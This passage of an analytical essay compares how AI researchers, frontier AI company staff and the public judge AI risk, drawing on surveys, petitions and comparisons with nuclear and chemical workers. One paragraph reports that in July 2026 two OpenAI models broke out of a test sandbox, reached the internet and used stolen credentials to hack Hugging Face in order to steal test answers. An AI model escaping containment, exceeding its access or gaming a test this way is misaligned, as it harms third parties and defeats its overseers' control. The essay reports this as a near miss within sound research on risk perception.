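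The balance between self-selection and socialisation could differ outside nuclear power. Offshore workers may take the job for the pay, without strong views about oil platforms, which would leave more room for experience to shape what they think. The same may be true of people who work with industrial solvents, since few people have an opinion about solvents beforehand.

A study that settled the question would begin with applicants, before any employer had made them an offer. Every year for perhaps ten years, researchers would ask the same questions of those who joined the industry, including any who later resigned, and of similar applicants who went elsewhere. The questions would need to cover the chance of a specified accident as well as "risk". They would also need to cover a dreaded technology unrelated to the job, to show whether staff had become calmer about everything or only about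 their own plant. An outside body would have to hold the answers, because recruits might not admit to their employer that they were worried.

The study would not have to be enormous. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and one person's ratings in two different years correlate at 0.6. Changes in individual ratings would then have a standard deviation of

1.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)) ≈ 1.34.

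The researchers would need about 63 recruits and 63 people in the comparison group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an average change of 0.67, and about 314 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a change of 0.3.

Employers could also help to separate socialisation from the other causes. Many large companies move new graduates between departments during their first year or two. If a nuclear operator assigned graduates at random to start in production or safety inspection, the two groups would initially have the same views on average. Any difference in their ratings six months later, beyond what chance would produce, would come from the departments.

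## AI researchers compared with the public

Surveys of AI researchers, like most surveys of nuclear staff, are given to each person only once. The answers can still be compared with the public's, because some survey teams reused questions from opinion polls and others surveyed both groups. AI researchers count as practitioners whether they work at companies or universities, but most who answer surveys work at universities, so their answers are a poor guide to the views of staff at frontier AI companies.

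### The same worries, but more hope

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what its University College London team believes is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. Several of the questions came from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics.

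| Question | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Less than 1% | 36% |
| Three harms chosen most often | Disinformation, use of data without consent, cybercrime | The same three |
| Fourth harm | Fewer social interactions | Worse customer service |

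O'Donovan and colleagues had expected the two groups to differ markedly and were surprised by their agreement about harms. But respondents chose these harms from a list, so the results rank each group's worries without measuring how strong they are. Disinformation could have come first in both groups even if 80 per cent of researchers and 40 per cent of the public had picked it.

Asking whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks has a different weakness, because a group's answer depends on how it rates both. Suppose researchers and the public both rate AI's risks at 5 out of 10, but researchers rate its benefits at 8 and the public rates them at 4. Researchers will say the benefits outweigh the risks and the public will say the opposite, even though both groups rate the risks the same.

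Something similar seems to have happened in another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. Bao, Calice and Brossard questioned 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with a sample of the public. They used a statistical method that groups people by similar patterns of answers.

| Type | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
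| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

If the sceptical type saw high risks and few benefits, as the name suggests, the share who saw high risks was

scientists: 40.9 + 9.5 = 50.4 per cent

public: 21.2 + 25.3 = 46.5 per cent

and the share who saw high benefits was

scientists: 40.9 + 20.6 = 61.5 per cent

public: 21.2 + 4.4 = 25.6 per cent.

On this reading, AI scientists and the public perceived almost the same level of risk but differed greatly over benefits. Many AI scientists evidently saw both large benefits and high risks.

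In 2025 the Pew Research Center published a similar comparison, based on surveys of more than 5,000 members of its regular panel and 1,013 US-based researchers who had published on AI. The researchers were much more optimistic than the public, especially about medical care, the economy and education. Pew asked how positive people felt about AI's effects, so this gap could also come mostly from different views of AI's benefits. Both groups wanted more regulation.

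O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that in AI "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step away. Their study does not test this well because it had no separate sample of people one step away, such as investors or scientists in neighbouring fields. The public, who are further away still, were much less enthusiastic about AI than the researchers.

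### How the question shapes the answer

Two surveys reached opposite results about whether AI companies should need permission to train their models on other people's work. In the London survey, 47 per cent of university researchers and 43 per cent of those in industry wanted companies to get the creators' explicit permission. In an earlier poll, only 37 per cent of the British public wanted this, which makes researchers look stricter than the public.

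In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public whether companies should be allowed to train AI models on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Ninety per cent of the public and 64 per cent of the practitioners were against it, while 4 per cent of the public and 31 per cent of the practitioners were in favour.

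Part of the contradiction comes from people with no opinion. In the British poll, 25 per cent of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5 per cent of the researchers. Among people who did give an opinion, the share who wanted explicit permission was therefore

public: 37 ÷ 75 ≈ 49 per cent

university researchers: 47 ÷ 95 ≈ 49 per cent.

The researchers seemed stricter only because they were more willing to give an answer. The London survey also offered a middle option, in which creators could opt out. Loakman and Lin's survey made people who preferred that option choose for or against, and the public seems to have chosen mostly against.

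The two samples of the public also differed. Loakman and Lin found theirs through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's questionnaires. Artists and writers, who have a stake in copyright, may have been keener than others to reply. Loakman and Lin also removed practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5, which helped to cut that group from 102 to 76. The practitioners and the public differed significantly on every statement they rated. With samples this small, two percentages have to differ by about 17 points to pass the strict test Loakman and Lin used, so all the gaps were probably wide.

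The two groups' interests also diverge on copyright. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners' pay and careers may benefit from easy access to data, while the public may see a company profiting from work it did not pay for. But they also found a gap over whether AI can be creative, a question that does not directly affect anyone's income. Seventy-four per cent of the public strongly believed that it cannot, compared with 32 per cent of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may count any new combination of ideas as creative. If so, some of the gap comes from the two groups using the word differently, as may also be the case with "risk".

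O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent). Only 3.4 per cent of the answers named existential risk, which the team defines as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team contrasts this result with the usual story of computer scientists fixated on extinction.

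The figure depends partly on how the team divided the answers. Separate categories covered fears about keeping AI aligned with human values and under control (4.0 per cent), superintelligent systems (2.0 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 per cent) and the loss of human agency (1.0 per cent). If no answer was counted in more than one category, these four and the category behind the figure together made up 12 per cent, slightly more than malicious use. Not all of these answers were about catastrophe, so the true share lies somewhere between 3 and 12 per cent.

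Naming a worry is also different from judging how likely it is. A researcher who gives human extinction a 5 per cent chance but thinks a flood of misinformation is certain may well name misinformation. Nobody asked the public this open question, so the 3 per cent is not evidence of either a gap or agreement between researchers and the public.

Researchers' worries also varied with what they expected AI to become. Fifty-one per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or control as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent) and less likely to name hype (2 per cent against 10 per cent). Two researchers may therefore disagree about the danger because they expect different systems to be built, even if they agree about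 how dangerous a given system would be.

### Putting a number on catastrophe

The best-known estimates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times since 2016. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at major AI conferences and in journals. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

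The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Half of the respondents answered 5 per cent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least

(16.2 − 0.5 × 5) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 27 per cent.

The median and the mean can give quite different impressions of the same answers. The team also asked about extinction in several ways. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

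Wording had an even larger effect on the dates that researchers gave. They gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but gave AI the same chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap as an example of how much expert surveys depend on framing.

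The form of the answer can matter as much as the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100, the median was 5 per cent if they answered in per cent. If they had to answer as "one in" some number, it was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Five per cent, which was also the AI researchers' median, may simply be the sort of small number that comes to mind when people think in percentages.

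Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine better than people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Grace replies that people underrate the survey because of misunderstandings, caused partly by the team's brief description of its methods.

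AI systems have advanced greatly since the 2023 survey, and the researchers who answered it may have changed their minds. No survey with the same question and a comparable sample has replaced their 2023 answers. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the answers of 241 AI models with those of the same 1,321 researchers.

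Newer surveys differ in their questions and respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys a panel of experts. The median panelist expects that by 2040 AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century", which describes the size of AI's effects, not whether they will be good or bad.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 international experts in late 2025 to judge 24 kinds of risk from AI over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds and could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. This process corrects misunderstandings but can also pull people towards the majority. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest figure, 21.5 per cent, was for AI systems with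 dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

Here "catastrophic" meant something much less severe than extinction, so these numbers are less alarming than they look beside those of 2023. It covered more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equally serious and that experts may have had different ones in mind.

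The 24 risks also overlap. If 18 separate and independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85 per cent.

If they all described the same few events in different ways, the chance could be as low as 21.5 per cent. Nobody asked the experts for a single figure for the overall danger, so their views on it could have been anywhere in this range or outside it.

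Polls of the public mostly offer answers in words, such as "somewhat likely", rather than numerical probabilities. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a poll that YouGov conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. Of 1,770 American adults, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought the same of it escaping human control. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful.

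It is tempting to set the public's 53 per cent beside the researchers' 5 per cent, but the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. A rough conversion shows how much depends on what people mean by "likely". Suppose that the 53 per cent all meant a probability of 50 per cent and everyone else meant zero. The public's average would then be

0.53 × 50 ≈ 27 per cent,

well above the researchers' mean of 16.2 per cent. If by "likely" they meant 30 per cent, the average would be about 16 per cent and the gap would disappear. Since some of the others presumably meant more than zero, the public probably does see a greater danger of extinction than the researchers did in 2023. The size of the gap is unknown, and the two years between the surveys account for an unknown part of it.

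Some experts outside AI are worried too. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey of people who work on security but do not build AI. Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and they were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their jobs may make them quicker than other people to see threats.

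### How fast to go

Questions about the pace of development avoid some of these difficulties because they are about what people want, not how likely something is. Researchers and the public seem to have fairly similar views on pace.

In the 2024 London survey, 29 per cent of the researchers wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible and about four in ten did not, according to Tech Brew (2025). By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026).

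If the samples were comparable, opinion had probably changed between the two surveys. At least half of the researchers in the later survey wanted development to slow down, and anyone who wants that should also reject the fastest possible pace. But a researcher could want companies to slow down on the most powerful models and still want rapid progress on medical AI, which those who answered the earlier question about "AI" may have had in mind.

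Americans gave similar answers that autumn. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of adults held that view, while 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A CBS News poll a few weeks earlier, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Common Dreams reports that 68 per cent of more than 1,300 likely voters polled by Data for Progress supported a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence.

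The difference between "more than half" of the researchers and 64 or 68 per cent of the public is small compared with the differences over benefits, and question wording could account for it. People can say that something is developing too fast without accepting the particular remedy in a bill. A poll that describes a bill also usually describes the problem it is meant to solve.

Researchers and the public may have different reasons for wanting AI development to slow down. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver who worried most about losing his job, and Americans wanted the government to protect workers about as much as they wanted it to keep AI under control. In London's survey, 7 per cent of researchers named jobs as their greatest worry.

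### Company researchers, academics and safety researchers

If employers' interests affect AI researchers as they seem to affect toxicologists, those at companies should be less worried than those at universities. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements.

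| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

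The groups' responses to the first statement follow the order that employer interest would predict. But people in industry were less dismissive of the next three statements than academics were, including the one about wasted time, where a company's interest would seem most obvious.

The groups were also small. The published shares of each occupation fit a total of 86 people, not 111. With 86 people, there would be 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. If one of the seven had answered 5 to the first statement instead of 1, their average would have risen from 1.57 to 2.14.

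The answers to the first statement had a standard deviation of 1.19. For the difference between industry and academia to be statistically significant, it would have to reach about

1.96 × 1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/57) ≈ 0.70 points,

and it was 0.30. The same calculation for safety researchers and academics gives 0.93, and their difference was 1.70. Field's data therefore show that safety researchers think differently from other AI researchers, but not that company researchers think differently from academics.

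Safety researchers chose to work on the dangers of AI, presumably because they already thought them serious. Scientists who study the health effects of nanomaterials were also more cautious than those who develop them. Self-selection raises perceived risk among safety researchers, whereas it appears to lower it in the nuclear industry. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample had also taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, which supported Field's research.

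The larger London survey contains signs of an affiliation effect. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and less likely to mention environmental damage as their main worry (0 per cent against 2 per cent). But they worried more about hype (7 per cent against 4 per cent) and jobs (9 per cent against 7 per cent), and they wanted explicit permission for training data almost as often as academics did. These differences are much smaller than those between American toxicologists in industry and in universities.

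Among the experts who replied to Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people overstate those risks. At least 20 per cent must therefore have agreed with both statements, which seem to conflict. They may have thought that a danger can be worth working on even when campaigners exaggerate it.

Field also asked the experts how well they knew some AI safety terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. A third knew as little about the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people want. The experts least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such terms.

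Field infers that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism, and that people communicating about AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts. That may be right, but people who worry about catastrophic risk also have more reason to read about it. A researcher who considered the idea years ago and found it implausible would have had little reason to learn its vocabulary. The safety researchers knew less than the others about harder topics in ordinary machine learning.

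People who know more about radiation are usually less concerned about it, the opposite of what Field found for AI. This may be because the knowledge questions in Colorado and New Mexico had reassuring answers, whereas Field's terms come from writings meant to explain why AI could be dangerous. A test on a different topic, such as how companies monitor their models, might show a different relationship between knowledge and concern.

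### Who gets asked, and who replies

The proportion of safety researchers in a sample can decide what "AI experts" appear to think. Field's whole sample averaged 3.13 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it leaned very slightly towards agreement. A sample with equal numbers of safety researchers and academics would have averaged

(1.57 + 3.27) ÷ 2 = 2.42

and appeared to disagree, although nobody had changed their mind.

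An extreme case is the audience of a talk that Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave at Harvard University in March 2026. The talk was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 audience members answered the extinction question from the 2023 survey before and after the event.

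| Group | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Harvard audience, after the event | 60–80% | 56.9% |

The event raised the audience's average by about 6 points, but the audience had arrived already 34 points above the AI researchers. Who attends such a talk therefore seems to matter much more than an hour of argument. Some of the 34-point gap has other causes. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and gave them seven ranges to choose from. The researchers answered in 2023, before more than two years of rapid progress.

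Estimates shifted most among newcomers during the event. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that expertise makes people resistant to such arguments. The experts also had more time to hear the arguments beforehand, so they had less to learn from the talk.

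Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The wording comes from a statement that hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed in 2023. The audience was from or around Harvard, and 93 per cent agreed before the talk. Asked the same question, 70 per cent of American voters agreed in a 2023 poll, as did about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

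Forecasters can also look like a sample of experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes people who predicted how AI would score on various tests. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 per cent chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the 2023 survey of researchers, at most 51 per cent gave such an answer, whichever version of the question they were asked. Epoch AI thinks of the forecasters, in a deliberate oversimplification, as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Calling them simply "AI professionals" would be accurate but would give readers the wrong idea of what the profession thinks.

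Even a survey that invites a broad range of researchers has to rely on those who reply. About 14 per cent of the people invited took part in the 2023 survey, 10 per cent replied to Field, and O'Donovan and colleagues had usable answers from about 4 per cent. Suppose that a fifth of all researchers are very worried about AI, and that 20 per cent of the worried ones reply but only 12 per cent of the rest. The worried share of the replies is then

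(0.2 × 0.20) ÷ (0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.12) ≈ 29 per cent

instead of 20. The overall response rate in this example is 13.6 per cent, almost the same as in 2023. Dietterich's refusal suggests that some sceptics did stay away from that survey. The bias could run the other way in London, since a questionnaire about researchers' responsibilities and their relations with the public may attract people whose concerns are social.

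Survey teams could measure this non-response bias fairly cheaply by choosing a few hundred non-respondents at random, offering them a substantial payment to answer one or two questions, and comparing their answers with those of the original respondents. If most of them replied and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was also 5 per cent, the low response rate would matter much less.

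## Staff of frontier AI companies and the older pattern

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of staff at frontier AI companies, so their average view of the danger is unknown. Surveys of AI researchers have reached few of them. The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes industry leaders, but also scientists, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. The best evidence comes from 25 interviews, an employees' petition and the public statements of a few individuals.

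### Company and academic researchers in 25 interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could take over AI research. The worry is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one, and so on, perhaps faster than people can follow. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

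Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because it would speed up all the other risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. Several others, mostly academics, thought it possible but were not very concerned. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, though one current company researcher expected the change to be gradual. Academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome.

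Company staff said that they discussed self-improving AI regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. A PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked looking like crackpots. Both accounts describe workplace socialisation, which makes people more worried in the companies and less worried in universities. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies were also more worried because they had repeatedly seen confident predictions of AI's limits turn out to be false.

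Some participants also said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the companies. Self-selection seems to bring people who see little danger into the nuclear industry, but in AI it may bring in people who expect rapid progress. Expecting rapid progress is different from fearing it, although the two tended to go together in the London survey.

Field and colleagues did not choose their participants at random. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 accepted, 10 of whom came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and an AI model sorted participants' positions for the charts. With groups this small, only an extreme difference is reliable. Even if all seven company researchers had thought the risk severe, the difference would have been significant on the usual small-sample test only if at least five of the nine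 academics had disagreed.

### A resignation and the statements that followed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Unlike the safety researchers, who probably took their jobs because they were worried, he had worked on making the models more capable. He accused both companies of racing irresponsibly towards self-improving superintelligence (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*).

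Several people who still worked at the companies agreed with him. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

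Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more. Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, had collected his statement in a set of videos by current and former staff. A Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, also quotes an alignment engineer at OpenAI who thought the companies were racing "kind of blindfolded".

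These estimates are not clearly higher than those of outsiders. An estimate of "at least 10 per cent" is above the median for AI researchers in the 2023 survey (5 per cent), but could be below their mean (16.2 per cent) and the rough estimate of the public's average. The researchers' figures, however, also cover permanent disempowerment. Experts outside the companies have been just as worried. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Anthropic's future chief executive in 2016, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

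### What volunteers cannot show about their colleagues

The largest body of evidence is the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier companies have signed. It warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on 28 July, the day the petition appeared, when it had 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

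Signing the petition did not require estimating the probability of losing control of AI, and it does not imply a high estimate. Someone who thinks the probability is 1 per cent could reasonably want a way to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, had spoken to many signers and said that they did not want a pause. The signers also included recruiters and sales staff, who may know little more than the public about the technical dangers.

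Most staff probably did not sign, and the average depends mainly on them. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 500 of whom speak out and put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent. If the other 4,500 put it at 1 per cent, the average is

(500 × 10 + 4,500 × 1) ÷ 5,000 = 1.9 per cent.

If the others also think it is 10 per cent, the average is 10 per cent. Outsiders would see the same 500 statements in both cases, but in the first the staff would be much calmer than the average AI researcher, and in the second they would be fairly close to that average.

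Silence is also ambiguous. Employees may stay quiet because they think the danger is tiny, or because they are terrified but fear losing a job or a visa. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers (267 of 1,134) withheld their names, although the chief executive of Anthropic had signed under his own. This suggests that at least some worried staff do not want to be identified, but it does not show how many.

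Coxon and Marks also described what their colleagues believe. They were better placed to know than outsiders, but people tend to overestimate how widely others share their opinions, and a safety team's leader probably talks mostly to people who work on safety. VandeHei and Allen provide some support from a wider group. Over several months they spoke to dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly alarmed, though the people who talk to journalists are not a random sample either. O'Donovan and colleagues had surveyed AI researchers partly to find out whether the few powerful voices dominating public debate represented them, but most of their respondents worked at universities.

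### Six features compared

Staff of frontier AI companies differ from practitioners in older hazardous fields in several ways that could affect their risk estimates. The last column of the table shows whether each difference should raise or lower their estimates relative to outsiders'.

| Feature | Nuclear, chemical and offshore staff | Frontier AI staff | Predicted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident record | Many quiet years with a slowly changing technology | Few years, fast-changing models, a serious recent incident | Higher |
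| Who is exposed | Mostly staff and people nearby | Everyone | Slightly higher, if it has any effect |
| Perceived control | Usually high for their own plant | Possibly high for their own company, low for the industry | Lower for their own company |
| Financial stake | Products must seem safe | Products must seem safe and powerful | Lower, but less reliably |
| Outside experts | Closer to the practitioners than to the public | Divided | No clear direction |
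| Reasons for joining | Little fear of the technology, or good pay | For some, fear of the technology | Higher |

**Accident record.** Twenty quiet years on an oil platform are weak evidence about the next year, but they are evidence, because the platform stays much the same. AI companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe starts at 0.1 per cent a year and doubles every year. The chance of getting through the first five years without one is

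0.999 × 0.998 × 0.996 × 0.992 × 0.984 ≈ 97 per cent,

but the risk in the sixth year is 3.2 per cent, 32 times the risk in the first. Staff who took comfort from the quiet years would be badly wrong. They seem more likely to take alarm from the speed of change. Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist with a decade of experience in AI, wrote beside the petition that the pace of progress had surprised her every few months.

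AI staff also have a recent near miss to learn from. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. They were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

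Whether the breach makes staff more cautious probably depends, as in the near-miss experiments, on whether they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The models wrote tens of thousands of messages describing what they were trying to do, which makes the event harder to dismiss as luck. But the interviews took place a year before the breach, so the breach cannot be the original cause of researchers' concern.

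An offshore platform worker can escape the danger by taking a job ashore, but an AI researcher who fears extinction stays exposed after resigning, so fear for their own life is a weaker reason to leave. If fewer worried people leave, the remaining staff's average risk estimate will be higher. Exposure to a worldwide danger does not guarantee high estimates, however. Virologists would be as exposed as anyone to a pandemic from a laboratory, yet they put the chance of one lower than epidemiologists did.

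**Perceived control.** In Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Coxon is reported as saying that Anthropic believed itself to be the only responsible AI company and was racing to get there first for that reason. The industrial radiographers drew a similar line between their own sources and East European reactors. Suppose there are five companies, and a researcher gives their own a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and each of the others 3 per cent. If the chances are independent, the total is

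1 − 0.99 × 0.97⁴ ≈ 12 per cent.

That researcher could honestly put the risk above 10 per cent and still be optimistic about their own employer. A survey limited to AI in general would miss that optimism. Not all insiders are so confident, however, and Hubinger has remarked that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence.

An AI company, unlike a chemical company, might gain financially by announcing that its product could kill everyone, because a technology powerful enough to be dangerous is presumably powerful enough to be valuable. Critics quoted by VandeHei and Allen say that AI companies use their warnings to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour established firms. Some of the more sceptical interview participants also said that companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

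This theory explains executives' warnings better than those of ordinary staff. Coxon quit his job and accused his former employers of recklessness, which is poor marketing. Employees in the Palisade videos also insisted that their fears were sincere. Warnings could also lead to restrictions that cost companies a great deal. Anthropic's plan to caution investors about "catastrophic or existential risks" is weak evidence of what anyone believes, because companies have a legal interest in disclosing every conceivable risk. The affiliation effect among toxicologists still suggests that private estimates of risk would be somewhat lower at AI companies than at universities.

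Reactor engineers could rely on a safety analysis that most other engineers broadly accepted, but AI staff have nothing similar. Outside experts range from people who think extinction is likely to people who think the question is silly, so any employee can find a respected expert to support almost any estimate of the risk. Because outsiders disagree, researchers must also choose which ones to use before they can measure how far practitioners' estimates differ from outsiders'.

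Some people join AI companies because they think the technology is dangerous and want careful people to build it. Nuclear and offshore employers presumably recruit few people for that reason. This should raise the average risk estimate among AI company staff, particularly early employees and safety teams. The effect probably weakens as companies grow and hire more people for ordinary reasons, and it may be limited to a few companies. One interview participant, a Chinese professor, described Chinese AI companies as focused on applications and making money, and said people there doubted that an intelligence explosion was possible.

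### Does the older pattern transfer?

People who argue about AI companies rarely mention nuclear engineers or toxicologists, but much of what they say implies a view on whether AI staff resemble them. Coxon thinks the leaders of both companies are doing too little about a danger they acknowledge in private. Employees in the Palisade videos said that the companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, found it increasingly hard to influence the company's direction before she left in 2024. These accounts describe workplaces that reward confidence and wear down concern, as the older theories of socialisation and selective exit would predict.

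In November, a group of prominent outsiders went further and condemned Anthropic for a reckless race to recursive self-improvement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). This charge could be true even if Anthropic's staff estimate the risk correctly.

Marks argues that the people with the most senior jobs are the most worried, which is the reverse of the older pattern. VandeHei and Allen think it reckless to ignore warnings from people who see models before the public does. The company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed similarly argue from experience that people who work close to AI see how fast it is advancing, whereas people who work close to a reactor mostly see that nothing has gone wrong.

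The older pattern makes several predictions that the AI evidence can test, though not very severely.

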